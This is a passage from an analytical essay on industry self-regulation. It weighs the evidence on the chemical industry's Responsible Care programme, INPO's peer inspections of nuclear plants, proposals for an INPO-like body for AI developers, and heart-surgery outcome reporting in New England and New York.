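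The change between versions is a reason not to put much weight on the exact figure. The sample, the instruments and the main measure of pollution all changed, and a modest, uncertain effect became a large one. Neither version found an average benefit, and neither did King and Lenox, who used different methods.

The raw trend looks much better for the programme. According to the draft, average pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, and by 2.6 per cent a year at others. But members' plants started out dirtier, and dirty plants tend to improve faster whether or not they are in a programme, partly because they still have cheap improvements to make.

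The draft also offers tentative evidence that plants' pollution levels converged toward the middle. Membership seemed to worsen pollution at plants that had been relatively clean, but was less harmful, and sometimes beneficial, at the dirtiest ones. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that clean plants could use the code as a substitute for further effort, while dirty plants faced more pressure from other members and had more to learn from them. But the estimates showed a statistically significant reduction in pollution at only about 1 per cent of participating plants.

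### Fewer accidents

The same two researchers got a very different result for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 per cent reduction. They counted only accidents that killed at least one person or sent at least three to hospital.

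Members' plants had more of these accidents than non-members' plants. Slides presenting *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, give yearly rates of 1.59 per 100 plants for members and 1.12 for non-members. The benefit appears only after correcting for the kind of firm that joined. The researchers used the share of a firm's toxic releases that fell under strict federal air rules as an instrument for membership. A firm that already had to cut those releases could join Responsible Care at little extra cost, and the equipment for capturing gases should not affect how often workers are hurt.

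The 69 per cent figure is doubtful. It implies that without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the actual rate elsewhere. The result is also significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than researchers usually require.

The model's estimates are also inconsistent. Accidents that involved the production process or breaches of rules related to the code made up about two thirds of all accidents in the data. Yet the model estimates that the programme prevented 5.75 of these per 100 plants, almost twice its estimate for all accidents, and the two estimates cannot both be right. For fatal accidents alone, the estimated benefit was not significant.

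A simpler method, which matches members' plants with non-members' plants with similar measured characteristics, gave a smaller estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would still be a drop of around 30 per cent, and it seems more believable. But matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences, and if these made members' plants more accident-prone, the true reduction could be larger.

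A programme that reduced accidents but not pollution would make economic sense. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that safety often improves when senior managers pay attention to it, and Responsible Care required them to. A chief executive had to sign the annual report and face other chief executives at meetings. Workers have their own reasons to cooperate, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs. But cutting toxic releases often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not limit some of them, so a firm might spend a lot and gain little.

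This is consistent with firms adopting a rival's safety practice mainly when it also benefits them. Peer pressure and self-assessment may be enough to make managers adopt cheap, useful practices they have neglected, but there is little sign that they make chemical firms accept large costs for the benefit of outsiders. However, the accident evidence is thinner than the pollution evidence because it rests on 304 accidents and one pair of researchers.

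### When auditors arrived

King and Lenox thought independent verification might fix the programme, and the association made third-party certification mandatory from 2005. The Tuck School of Business cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". Later studies of the reform are less encouraging.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared members' emissions before and after certification with those of plants outside the programme, using instrumental variables to account for self-selection. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions, and this result held under several sets of assumptions.

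*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents using data from 1,136 facilities over the same period. It subtracted the change at other facilities from the change at members' facilities after certification, so that anything affecting the whole industry would cancel out. It found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

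These findings do not rule out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are too rare for a precise estimate. They also cover only what certification added, not whether the programme worked before. If peer pressure had already prevented the accidents that were easiest to prevent, auditors may have had less to improve. About half of the members had already gone through a voluntary outside review by July 2000, so the new requirement was a smaller change for them.

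The auditors' criteria may matter more. Nash describes the voluntary reviews that the association introduced in 1994. A consulting firm led teams of industry managers and outsiders, who interviewed staff and walked around the plant. The teams checked, for instance, that a company had a documented plan for dealing with a transport accident, but not that the plan would work. The company owned the final report and decided who could read it. If mandatory certification followed the same approach, it made input measures more reliable without giving outsiders much more information about outcomes.

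The programme's public advisory panel had a similar limitation, because its members were outsiders who depended on the industry for their information. A former member, writing in Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, gives the companies considerable credit and says the panel saw statistics showing large falls in accidents and toxic releases. But the panel had no research staff or budget of its own. The association chose the panel's agenda and speakers, and plant managers led its tours.

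### Calmer investors

Responsible Care also aimed to restore confidence in the industry, and the evidence of success is stronger here. Barnett and King examined 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that each injured or killed someone. For 735 firms with chemical operations, they predicted how each share price would move with the wider market and measured how far it departed from that prediction over five days.

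Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their share value. The loss rose to about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the programme began. The researchers found no evidence that the loss shrank simply because investors stopped worrying as time passed after Bhopal.

The benefit was that accidents at members' plants now did less damage to everyone else. Members were no better protected than non-members from an accident at another company. Non-members therefore gained as much as the members who paid for the programme. This created a clear opportunity for free-riding, yet the members kept the programme going.

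Barnett and King think communication explains the effect. Members gave thousands of plant tours, met local officials and helped one another respond when something went wrong. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears about it and valued the company's openness. An accident may cause less alarm when people already know what a plant does and what could go wrong there.

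This was a good thing only if people had become better informed, rather than merely reassured. Barnett and King measured neither the communication nor the safety of the plants. If Responsible Care made serious accidents rarer, investors had some reason to treat each one as bad luck. But they could have been equally calm about firms that had only talked to their neighbours. *Irresponsible Care*, a report by the campaign group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, takes the cynical view that the association started the programme to deflect criticism.

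The large companies created Responsible Care because they feared that another firm's accident would hurt them. If such accidents no longer hurt them, they have less reason to press the laggards to improve.

### The industry's own figures

The association presents the programme as a success on both safety and the environment. American Chemistry Council's *Celebrating 30 Years of Responsible Care* states that member companies are five times safer than US manufacturing as a whole and almost three times safer than the chemical industry overall. A more recent summary, American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), reports these changes among members since 2017:

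- Hazardous air pollutants fell by 6 per cent.
- Greenhouse gas intensity fell by 14 per cent and energy intensity by 5 per cent.
- The intensity of sulphur oxide emissions fell by 39 per cent, and that of nitrogen oxides by 15 per cent.

It adds that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits.

These figures measure outcomes, which the original codes did not require, and they include years that the academic studies do not cover. But the environmental figures include no comparison with firms outside the programme, so they cannot show what membership contributed. Most of them are also intensities, which can fall while total emissions rise if production grows fast enough.

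The safety claim does include a comparison, but the firms compared are not similar. The claim also seems to conflict with the higher accident rate that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found at members' plants. Differences in measurement could explain the conflict. They measured serious accidents per plant, and members' plants are larger, so a member could have more accidents per plant but fewer injuries per worker. The two sets of figures also cover different years.

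### Codes with penalties

Other American trade associations wrote environmental codes at about the same time, and some enforced them more strictly. Nash compares Responsible Care with codes for chemical distributors, forestry and paper companies, and textile makers. The table describes the codes as of about 2000.

| Code | Required for membership? | Outside checks | Strongest response to a laggard |
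|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical makers) | Yes | Optional | Pressure from other members |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | Yes | Mandatory | Expulsion |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forestry and paper) | Yes | Optional | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textiles) | No | None | Little beyond informal pressure |

Lenox's suggestion that the threat of expulsion keeps poor performers away comes from research with Nash on these four programmes. It is plausible because a firm that expects inspection and possible expulsion has less to gain from joining only to hide poor performance. But with only four programmes, other differences between the industries could explain the pattern. The finding also concerns which firms join, so it does not show whether the programmes made their members cleaner.

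The distributors' association was the strictest. In 1992 it suspended several companies for failing to submit their self-assessments on time. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. After it introduced on-site audits in 1998, it expelled nine more for refusing them. It did not publish the names of the companies it expelled. A company that failed an audit had a year to correct the problems and had to pay for another visit.

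Distributors accepted a mandatory audit largely because of their suppliers. Responsible Care required chemical makers to check how distributors handled their products, and distributors were tired of a different audit from each maker. A single audit saved them trouble and reassured their suppliers. For distributors of especially hazardous chemicals, a group of 18 manufacturers also paid for inspections that covered both written procedures and actual practice, such as how workers unloaded trucks.

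The textile code had a different commercial purpose. About a third of the association's members took part, mainly those selling to brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had their own standards. These members wanted to stand out from cheaper imports, so they had a reason to advertise high standards but didn't need the rest of the industry to meet them.

Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on the firms they trade with. A manufacturer has a direct interest in knowing how its distributors behave and can stop using a careless one, but it has much less power over a careless competitor. Chemical makers could therefore demand inspections of their distributors that they had not yet required of one another.

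## Peer inspection among US nuclear operators

Every American utility with a nuclear plant lets engineers from other companies inspect the plant, and the utility's chief executive learns how all the other plants scored. The chemical makers' code required neither during its first decade. Nuclear operators accepted this scrutiny after part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and said the industry must also set and police its own. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that the utilities fund and whose board is made up of their executives.

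*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain how the industry changed after the Three Mile Island accident. Officials recalled that utilities had previously had little to do with one another. After the accident, the companies saw that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them, which made each a hostage to the others' conduct. Rees considers the resulting self-regulation surprisingly successful. The interviews are good evidence of why the companies cooperated, but they can't show how much safer the plants became.

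### Inside an inspection

The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's 2011 report, 26 utilities then ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors and a third were industry staff on loan for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and could not come from the utility under review.

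An inspection takes five to six weeks. The team analyses plant data for two weeks, spends two weeks on site, and then writes its report and reviews it with INPO's president. The team examines operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and how well the plant finds and corrects its mistakes. Inspectors watch operators respond to problems in a simulator and, where possible, watch the real plant start up or shut down. They also use outcome measures, such as workers' radiation exposure and the performance of safety systems. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want operators to aim only at ticking boxes. In the chemical industry's voluntary reviews, by contrast, a team would check that a plan existed but not that it would work.

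The visits also spread good methods, since inspectors bring ideas with them and take others home. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's president told the oil spill commission in 2010 that some 13,000 people had served as reviewers. INPO posts useful lessons on a private website after removing the plant's name.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. At the time of the commission's report, about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At an annual conference, INPO's president takes the chief executives into a private room and reads out every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former nuclear executive compared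 to an Academy Award.

### Peers, insurers and a regulator

The meeting works partly through embarrassment. One chief executive said it gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". The other operators may also lend the weak plant some of their own experts, partly because they have a financial interest in its safety. Reddy explains in an essay on insurance and AI that American law makes every reactor owner pay an extra premium after a major accident at anyone's plant. A careless operator can therefore cost its peers money directly, as well as damage their reputation.

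A second source of pressure is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the operators. It covers damage to the plant, decontamination and lost power production. NEIL's staff can look at the grades in INPO's office, and sites with top grades pay lower premiums. An operator that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would risk losing its cover. No operator had left INPO by the time of the commission's report.

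Before INPO existed, insurance alone had not made nuclear plants safe enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that operators were already insured against harm to the public when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Insurers can reward safety through premiums only if they know which plants are safe, and INPO's inspections now help them judge this.

The third is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to close. It runs its own inspections and meets four times a year with INPO, which also tells it about serious problems at particular plants. An operator that ignores its peers therefore risks attracting the NRC's attention.

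*Changing Business as Usual* gives two examples of what can happen without that power. From 2004 the US financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market. Electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the environmental regulator stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

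### Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of these pressures came at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988 Zack Pate, then INPO's president, set out its history in a confidential letter to the company's board, and Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC. The main events were these:

- **December 1984:** INPO's inspectors found clear signs of declining performance and told the chief executive and chief operating officer in person.
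- **December 1985:** The next inspection, held early because of these concerns, led to a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", but management was defensive.
- **Spring 1986:** Pate met the two executives privately, and a follow-up visit found more problems among the operators.
- **October 1986:** The plant had improved in some areas, and its grade rose to 4.
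- **March 1987:** The NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.
- **September 1987:** INPO inspected again, found many of the same problems and gave the plant another 5.

In the company's internal interviews, witnesses described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights in the control room. By one account, everyone in the room was asleep on one occasion. When INPO asked to see the interviews, the company first refused, and agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

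The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's letter suggests otherwise. In late 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to management, and when that had no effect, they told the NRC. The NRC's account of the order likewise cites information it received in March 1987. The commission also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after receiving one.

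INPO had correctly diagnosed the problem long before the order. Its inspectors raised doubts about corporate management in 1984, but in 1987 the company was still blaming the plant's operators. For over two years, executives rejected their peers' private criticism and did not change their behaviour.

Pate's letter took the matter beyond those executives to the directors. He wrote that nobody at headquarters had been held to account and that moving the same managers into new posts would solve little. He also had INPO ask the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's other owners and senior NRC officials. INPO made this request openly and Austin complied, although *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes INPO as leaking damaging information to the regulator. In March Philadelphia Electric announced a new president and said its chairman and chief executive would retire the following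 month.

The company paid heavily for the delay. The shutdown had cost about $250 million by the time the NRC allowed a restart in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The oil spill commission reported that the industry concluded INPO had "a great deal of clout". That may have made later private warnings more effective, because executives now knew what could happen if they ignored one.

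### A better record, with several causes

The industry's performance improved greatly. INPO's president told the oil spill commission that a typical reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum possible annual output in the 1980s and around 91 per cent by 2010. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. Workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

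These are outcome measures, which is more than the chemical code required of its members. The grades suggest that the weakest plants improved, since no plant was in the bottom category for two decades. But INPO sets the grades itself, so they are less independent evidence than the count of shutdowns.

Other things changed besides INPO. The presidential commission had asked for stricter federal rules as well as self-policing, so plants also faced more pressure from the government. Plants gained years of operating experience, and the industry standardised many procedures. In the 1980s most operators were local monopolies whose prices state regulators set. From the late 1990s many states opened electricity generation to competition, and companies that ran whole fleets of reactors bought plants from local utilities. These owners could keep more of the profit from extra output, which gave them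 a strong reason to avoid shutdowns. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit in the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

Separating these causes is harder than in the chemical industry because every nuclear utility joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. The closest thing to an estimate is a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect on the nuclear fleet. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the study found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A model can show that INPO plausibly caused these improvements, but its results depend on what the modellers assume would have happened without INPO.

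The results also concern reliability more than disasters. The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979, but such accidents are rare even at fairly dangerous plants. If 100 reactors run for 30 years, and each has a one in 3,000 chance of a serious accident every year, there is a 37 per cent chance that none occurs. If the risk is ten times smaller, the chance is 90 per cent. Three decades without a disaster would be unsurprising in either case. Fewer shutdowns probably indicate better-run plants, but they don't show how close a plant has come to a catastrophe.

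Reliability also helps explain why operators cooperated. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Many of the habits that prevent shutdowns also prevent accidents, so an operator that copied a careful peer could expect to make more money. Chemical firms had less to gain from cutting toxic releases. INPO's success is therefore weaker evidence about safety measures that only cost money, such as delaying a product.

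### Grades the public cannot see

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot find out its grade from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so they have to trust an industry-funded body to inspect the industry properly. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has asked whether its funding creates a conflict of interest. That criticism is hard to test because outsiders cannot compare INPO's secret judgements with what later happened at each plant.

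The case for secrecy is that inspectors depend on people admitting mistakes. A manager who expects an admission to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit has good reason to say less. Without secrecy, INPO's president might soften a grade that could start a campaign against the plant, and chief executives might send lawyers to the annual meeting. The oil spill commission says the meeting is meant to lay out the facts rather than shame or punish.

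Peach Bottom supports only part of this argument. INPO wrote to the company bluntly, which might have been harder in public. But confidentiality did not make the executives candid. They tried to withhold the most important evidence from INPO.

The public had another source of information, because the NRC could investigate the plant and question its owners openly. At a public meeting in September 1987, the agency's chairman gave the company's executives what a spokesman called the strongest such rebuke he had heard from the chairman (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). Secret grades are easier to defend when a public regulator can check the plants independently.

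That check may be weakening. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and Camacho reports that its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified many of the planned changes by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh also describes INPO's reviews as far more intrusive than the NRC's. If the agency relies on INPO and inspects less itself, more of the information about plant safety will come from reports that the public cannot read.

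### Why the oil industry had no equivalent

The oil spill commission concluded that offshore drilling could copy INPO's principles but not its exact design. The Deepwater Horizon disaster had shown that the industry's reputation depends on its worst performers. Companies also need federal permission to drill, as they do to run a reactor, so the government could make membership a condition of access. Officials were unlikely ever to match the industry's technical knowledge, which made inspectors from within the industry useful.

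But drilling companies had more secrets to protect from one another. Reactors stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, while drilling rigs move between very different sites and use technology that keeps changing. The official then in charge of offshore regulation warned that companies might resist inspections that exposed confidential techniques to competitors. The industry also ranged from large global companies to small independents, and executives wanted assurance that cooperating on safety would not lead to antitrust claims.

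The oil spill commission recommended an industry safety institute despite these differences, noting that nuclear utilities had also been fragmented before their own accident. The institute would have expert staff, conduct regular audits and protect trade secrets. The commission insisted that it be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, which had a record of opposing stronger safety rules. INPO keeps a similar separation and cannot advocate for nuclear power.

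### Proposals for an AI version

Several writers have proposed borrowing from INPO for AI. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies already meet one of the conditions that produced INPO, because a dramatic accident at one would harm the reputation of all.

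In Project Glasswing, Anthropic recruited more than 50 organisations to test its Mythos model before public release. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* (2026) suggests turning the project into an independent body covering every leading developer. It says the body would need expert assessors, broad participation, consequences for staying out, and regulators, insurers or courts to give its judgements weight. It also notes that American nuclear power stagnated for decades after INPO's founding. This matters for the comparison with AI because utilities were not racing to release a better reactor every few months.

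Other proposals are modeled on FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis called for an AI standards body of this kind. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out a detailed design with mandatory membership, rules that have the force of law, and a board on which independent members outnumber industry members. INPO has none of these features. It has worked without them because it had the backing of an insurer and a regulator, which the Frontier Model Forum cannot yet count on.

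AI developers lack three conditions in particular.

When INPO began, few utilities were direct rivals. They mostly sold electricity in their own territories, so an engineer visiting from another state was no threat to the plant's business. Some operators later competed in electricity markets, but they still sold an identical product and had few valuable trade secrets. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a visiting inspector could learn what a rival's next model can do. Thomas's design partly avoids this problem because full-time staff would do the inspections, and people on loan from companies would only help draft rules. But inspectors would then no longer carry good practices directly between companies, which was one of INPO's main benefits.

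US nuclear operators have a single regulator, the NRC, with resident inspectors, established rules and a clear procedure for ordering a shutdown. AI developers have no exact counterpart. As of August 2026, ARI (2026) described three state laws on safety frameworks and several competing proposals in Congress, while the federal government was blocking some model releases on unspecified criteria. Governments therefore have real power over AI developers, but an AI version of INPO that found a dangerous company would have no equivalent of the NRC to report it to.

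**Common insurance.** *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes a market that is only beginning to form, in which some large insurers exclude AI risks. Developers therefore have no shared insurer that could require membership or charge poor performers more. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends compulsory insurance and suggests that developers could form a mutual like NEIL. This may be the easiest condition to create by law, but an insurer would still need a reliable way to tell safe developers from dangerous ones.

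Even INPO has trouble recruiting companies that were not involved in its early years. According to Camacho, only one of nine firms in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others said they might join later. Aalo Atomics, one of the start-ups, said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Many of these firms have no working plant yet, so they have no shutdowns to avoid. They may become more interested when they need insurance, because insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

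## Heart surgeons who shared their death rates

Deaths after heart surgery are common enough to help compare safety records, whereas serious nuclear accidents are too rare to show which operators are safest. In the north-eastern United States around 1990, about 4 per cent of patients who had coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked artery, died in hospital. Surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont shared their death rates with one another in confidence, while New York State published its hospitals' rates. Deaths fell under both arrangements, but researchers disagree about how much of the fall either one caused.

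The confidential arrangement began as an attempt to prove government figures wrong. In 1986 the agency that runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, started publishing hospitals' death rates. Doctors complained that the figures made too little allowance for how ill the patients had been. *Lessons learned from the northern New England Cardiovascular Disease Study Group* (Likosky, 2012) recounts that Stephen Plume, who led heart surgery at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center, asked the region's four other heart surgery programmes to help check the figures. These programmes were Dartmouth's traditional competitors, but no surgeon did enough operations alone to tell a real difference in death rates from chance. The five programmes agreed on a one-page form for every patient and became the Northern New England Cardiovascular Disease Study Group.

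Their own data showed that the differences were real. In the first 3,000 or so operations, after adjusting for how ill the patients were, death rates ranged from 2.3 to 5.7 per cent across hospitals and from 2.2 to 9.3 per cent across surgeons (Iribarne, Leavitt and colleagues, 2020, *The 30-Year Influence of a Regional Consortium on Quality Improvement*).

### Allowing for sicker patients

A hospital that accepts sicker patients will lose more of them even if its care is excellent. Risk adjustment deals with this by comparing a hospital's actual deaths with the number expected if the same patients had received average care. Statisticians use past records to estimate how much each risk factor, such as age, kidney failure or a recent heart attack, changes a patient's chance of dying. They then add up the chances for all the hospital's patients to get the expected number of deaths. If ten patients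 each have a 2 per cent chance of dying and ten others each have an 8 per cent chance, the expected number is one.

In 2002, two Massachusetts hospitals each had 15 deaths within 30 days of surgery (Normand and Shahian, 2007, *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling*).

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 381 | 419 |
| Actual deaths | 15 | 15 |
| Actual death rate | 3.94% | 3.58% |
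| Expected death rate | 2.94% | 1.91% |
| Expected deaths | 11.2 | 8.0 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 1.34 | 1.87 |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 2.9% | 4.1% |

The last row is the ratio above it multiplied by the state's overall death rate, 2.19 per cent. Hospital A had the higher actual death rate, but its patients were sicker, and after adjustment Hospital B looks clearly worse.

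Even Hospital B may just have been unlucky. A hospital that should expect eight deaths will have 15 or more just under 2 per cent of the time. With 13 hospitals in the state, the chance that at least one would look this bad by luck alone is about one in five. Figures for individual surgeons are even less reliable. A surgeon who loses four of 140 patients in a year has a death rate of 2.9 per cent, and one more death would raise it to 3.6 per cent.

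The method also depends on accurate records. If Hospital B recorded more of its patients' existing illnesses, its expected deaths might rise from 8 to 10. Its ratio would then fall from 1.87 to 1.5 without any improvement in its care.

### Watching one another operate

In 1990 and 1991 the northern New England group tried to reduce deaths in three ways. Each hospital received regular reports on results for the region, the hospital and individual surgeons, without the surgeons' names. Staff were trained in quality improvement methods borrowed from industry. Surgical teams, including nurses and the technicians who run the heart-lung machine, visited other hospitals to watch operations.

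Sipkoff's *Cardiologists Call Collaboration Heart of Effort To Improve Care* reports that the visitors described what they had seen and asked questions, but did not criticise. These descriptions could still be uncomfortable. In Relias Media's *Cutting bypass variation, collaborative saves lives*, the group's research director, Gerald O'Connor, recalls that three of the four teams that visited Dartmouth said it had no process for care after surgery. Dartmouth's staff thought they had one, but each person followed their own. The hospital then adopted a standard plan.

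Shared data let the group test ideas from the visits. One technician suggested that changes in patients' blood counts during surgery might affect their chances of survival. The data showed that the red blood cell count was related to the death rate, and the hospitals changed how low they would let the count fall.

O'Connor and his co-authors reported the overall results in *A regional intervention to improve the hospital mortality* (1996). They followed 15,095 consecutive bypass patients from July 1987 to July 1993, covering all 23 heart surgeons in the three states. The 6,488 patients who had surgery after the programme had 74 fewer deaths than expected, a reduction of 24 per cent, which works out to roughly 235 deaths instead of 310. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, and the reduction was fairly consistent across kinds of patient.

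Normand and Shahian add that the gap between providers narrowed markedly, which would mean that standards converged upward. Some narrowing was likely anyway, because a surgeon with a 9 per cent death rate in a small sample has probably been unlucky as well as less skilled, and bad luck tends not to last.

The group also found in its data that heart failure accounted for 65 per cent of deaths after bypass surgery and for most of the difference in death rates between surgeons, so it drew up a plan to prevent it. Between 1996 and 2002, the share of patients who died of heart failure fell from 1.37 to 0.74 per cent. Likosky calls this an 85 per cent reduction, but the rates work out to 46 per cent.

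### Massachusetts improved too

Risk adjustment accounts for changes in the patients, but not for improvements in surgery everywhere. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) therefore examined Massachusetts, which had no statewide programme for reporting outcomes. At the 12 hospitals studied, the death rate fell from 4.7 per cent in 1990 to 3.5 per cent in 1992 and 3.3 per cent in 1994. After risk adjustment, the rate was 35 per cent lower in 1992 than in 1990, and 42 per cent lower in 1994.

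The adjusted figures may exaggerate the improvement because they rely on administrative records, where patients can appear sicker only because hospitals record more of their illnesses. But even without adjustment, deaths fell by 26 per cent in the first two years, about as much as the northern New England group credited to its programme.

This seriously weakens the claim that the programme prevented 74 deaths, though it may still have prevented some. Massachusetts also had information about outcomes, because the federal government was still publishing hospitals' death rates and the national society of heart surgeons released a database to its members in 1990. The comparison is therefore evidence about what a regional programme adds, but it provides little evidence about whether surgeons benefit from seeing outcome data at all.

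Studies of Medicare patients disagree about whether the regions with programmes improved faster than the rest of the country. Ghali and colleagues found broadly similar trends everywhere. But Peterson, DeLong and colleagues found that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33 per cent in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 per cent nationally (*The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, 1998). According to Normand and Shahian, only northern New England matched New York's combination of rapid improvement and low death rates. These were the two regions with well-known programmes, and it is unlikely that both would have done best if neither programme had any effect.

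But the effect was probably smaller than the before-and-after figures suggest. New York's death rate in 1992 was about 17 per cent lower than if it had followed the national trend, which is roughly half of the 33 per cent fall. Even that difference may not all be due to the programme, because places that choose to measure their results may also try harder to improve them in other ways.

Later evidence suggests that any gain came soon after a programme began. *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (Hannan, Vaughan Sarrazin and colleagues, 2003) compared five regions that had public reporting or improvement programmes with the rest of the country from 1994 to 1999. The odds of death were 21 per cent lower in those regions. But the odds fell significantly over the period only in New Jersey, which started its programme during those years.

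Northern New England no longer has a clear lead. Its death rate was 1.8 per cent in 2012–2017, the same as the national figure for 2017. The programme may have helped its members improve sooner than they otherwise would have, with other hospitals catching up later. Iribarne and colleagues say they can't tell which of the early measures made the difference.

### New York publishes its results

New York's health department began collecting similar data in 1989. It started publishing hospitals' death rates in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. In *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (1994), Hannan and his co-authors studied 57,187 patients at all 30 hospitals in the state that performed bypass surgery. The risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41 per cent, from 4.17 per cent in 1989 to 2.45 per cent in 1992. They believed the programme had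 played a significant role in the decline.

The actual death rate fell by only 21 per cent, from 3.52 to 2.78 per cent. The adjusted rate fell further because patients appeared to be getting sicker. They may have been, but hospitals also had a new reason to record every illness. Normand and Shahian describe another trick, in which a surgeon who expects a patient to die adds a minor procedure so that the operation no longer counts as a simple bypass. When Massachusetts introduced its own report cards, it had experts check patients' records for such manipulation.

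Publishing death rates may have raised standards partly by removing some of the weakest surgeons. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system*, by Jha and Epstein, found that surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each release. It also found that a surgeon's or hospital's performance had no clear effect on its later market share, so publication doesn't seem to have worked mainly through patients choosing better surgeons. Mark Chassin, a former New York health commissioner, credited peer pressure and the health department's work with hospitals, according to *Managed competition* (1997).

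### The patients surgeons avoided

A surgeon can also improve a published death rate by refusing to operate on people who are likely to die. Risk adjustment should remove the temptation, because a very sick patient also raises the number of expected deaths. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give three reasons why it may not:

- Surgeons can see warning signs that the database doesn't record, so they can pick patients who are healthier than they look on paper.
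- A few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a few lucky survivals bring much less benefit.
- Weak surgeons do almost as well as good ones with healthy patients. By avoiding sick patients, they become harder to tell apart from their better colleagues.

The last of these is a form of shielding, and it works even though the public sees outcomes rather than procedures.

Many surgeons admitted to being more selective about their patients. Normand and Shahian cite a survey of heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, which also published report cards. In that survey, 63 per cent said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. In a New York study, 62 per cent of surgeons had refused at least one high-risk patient in the previous year because of public reporting.

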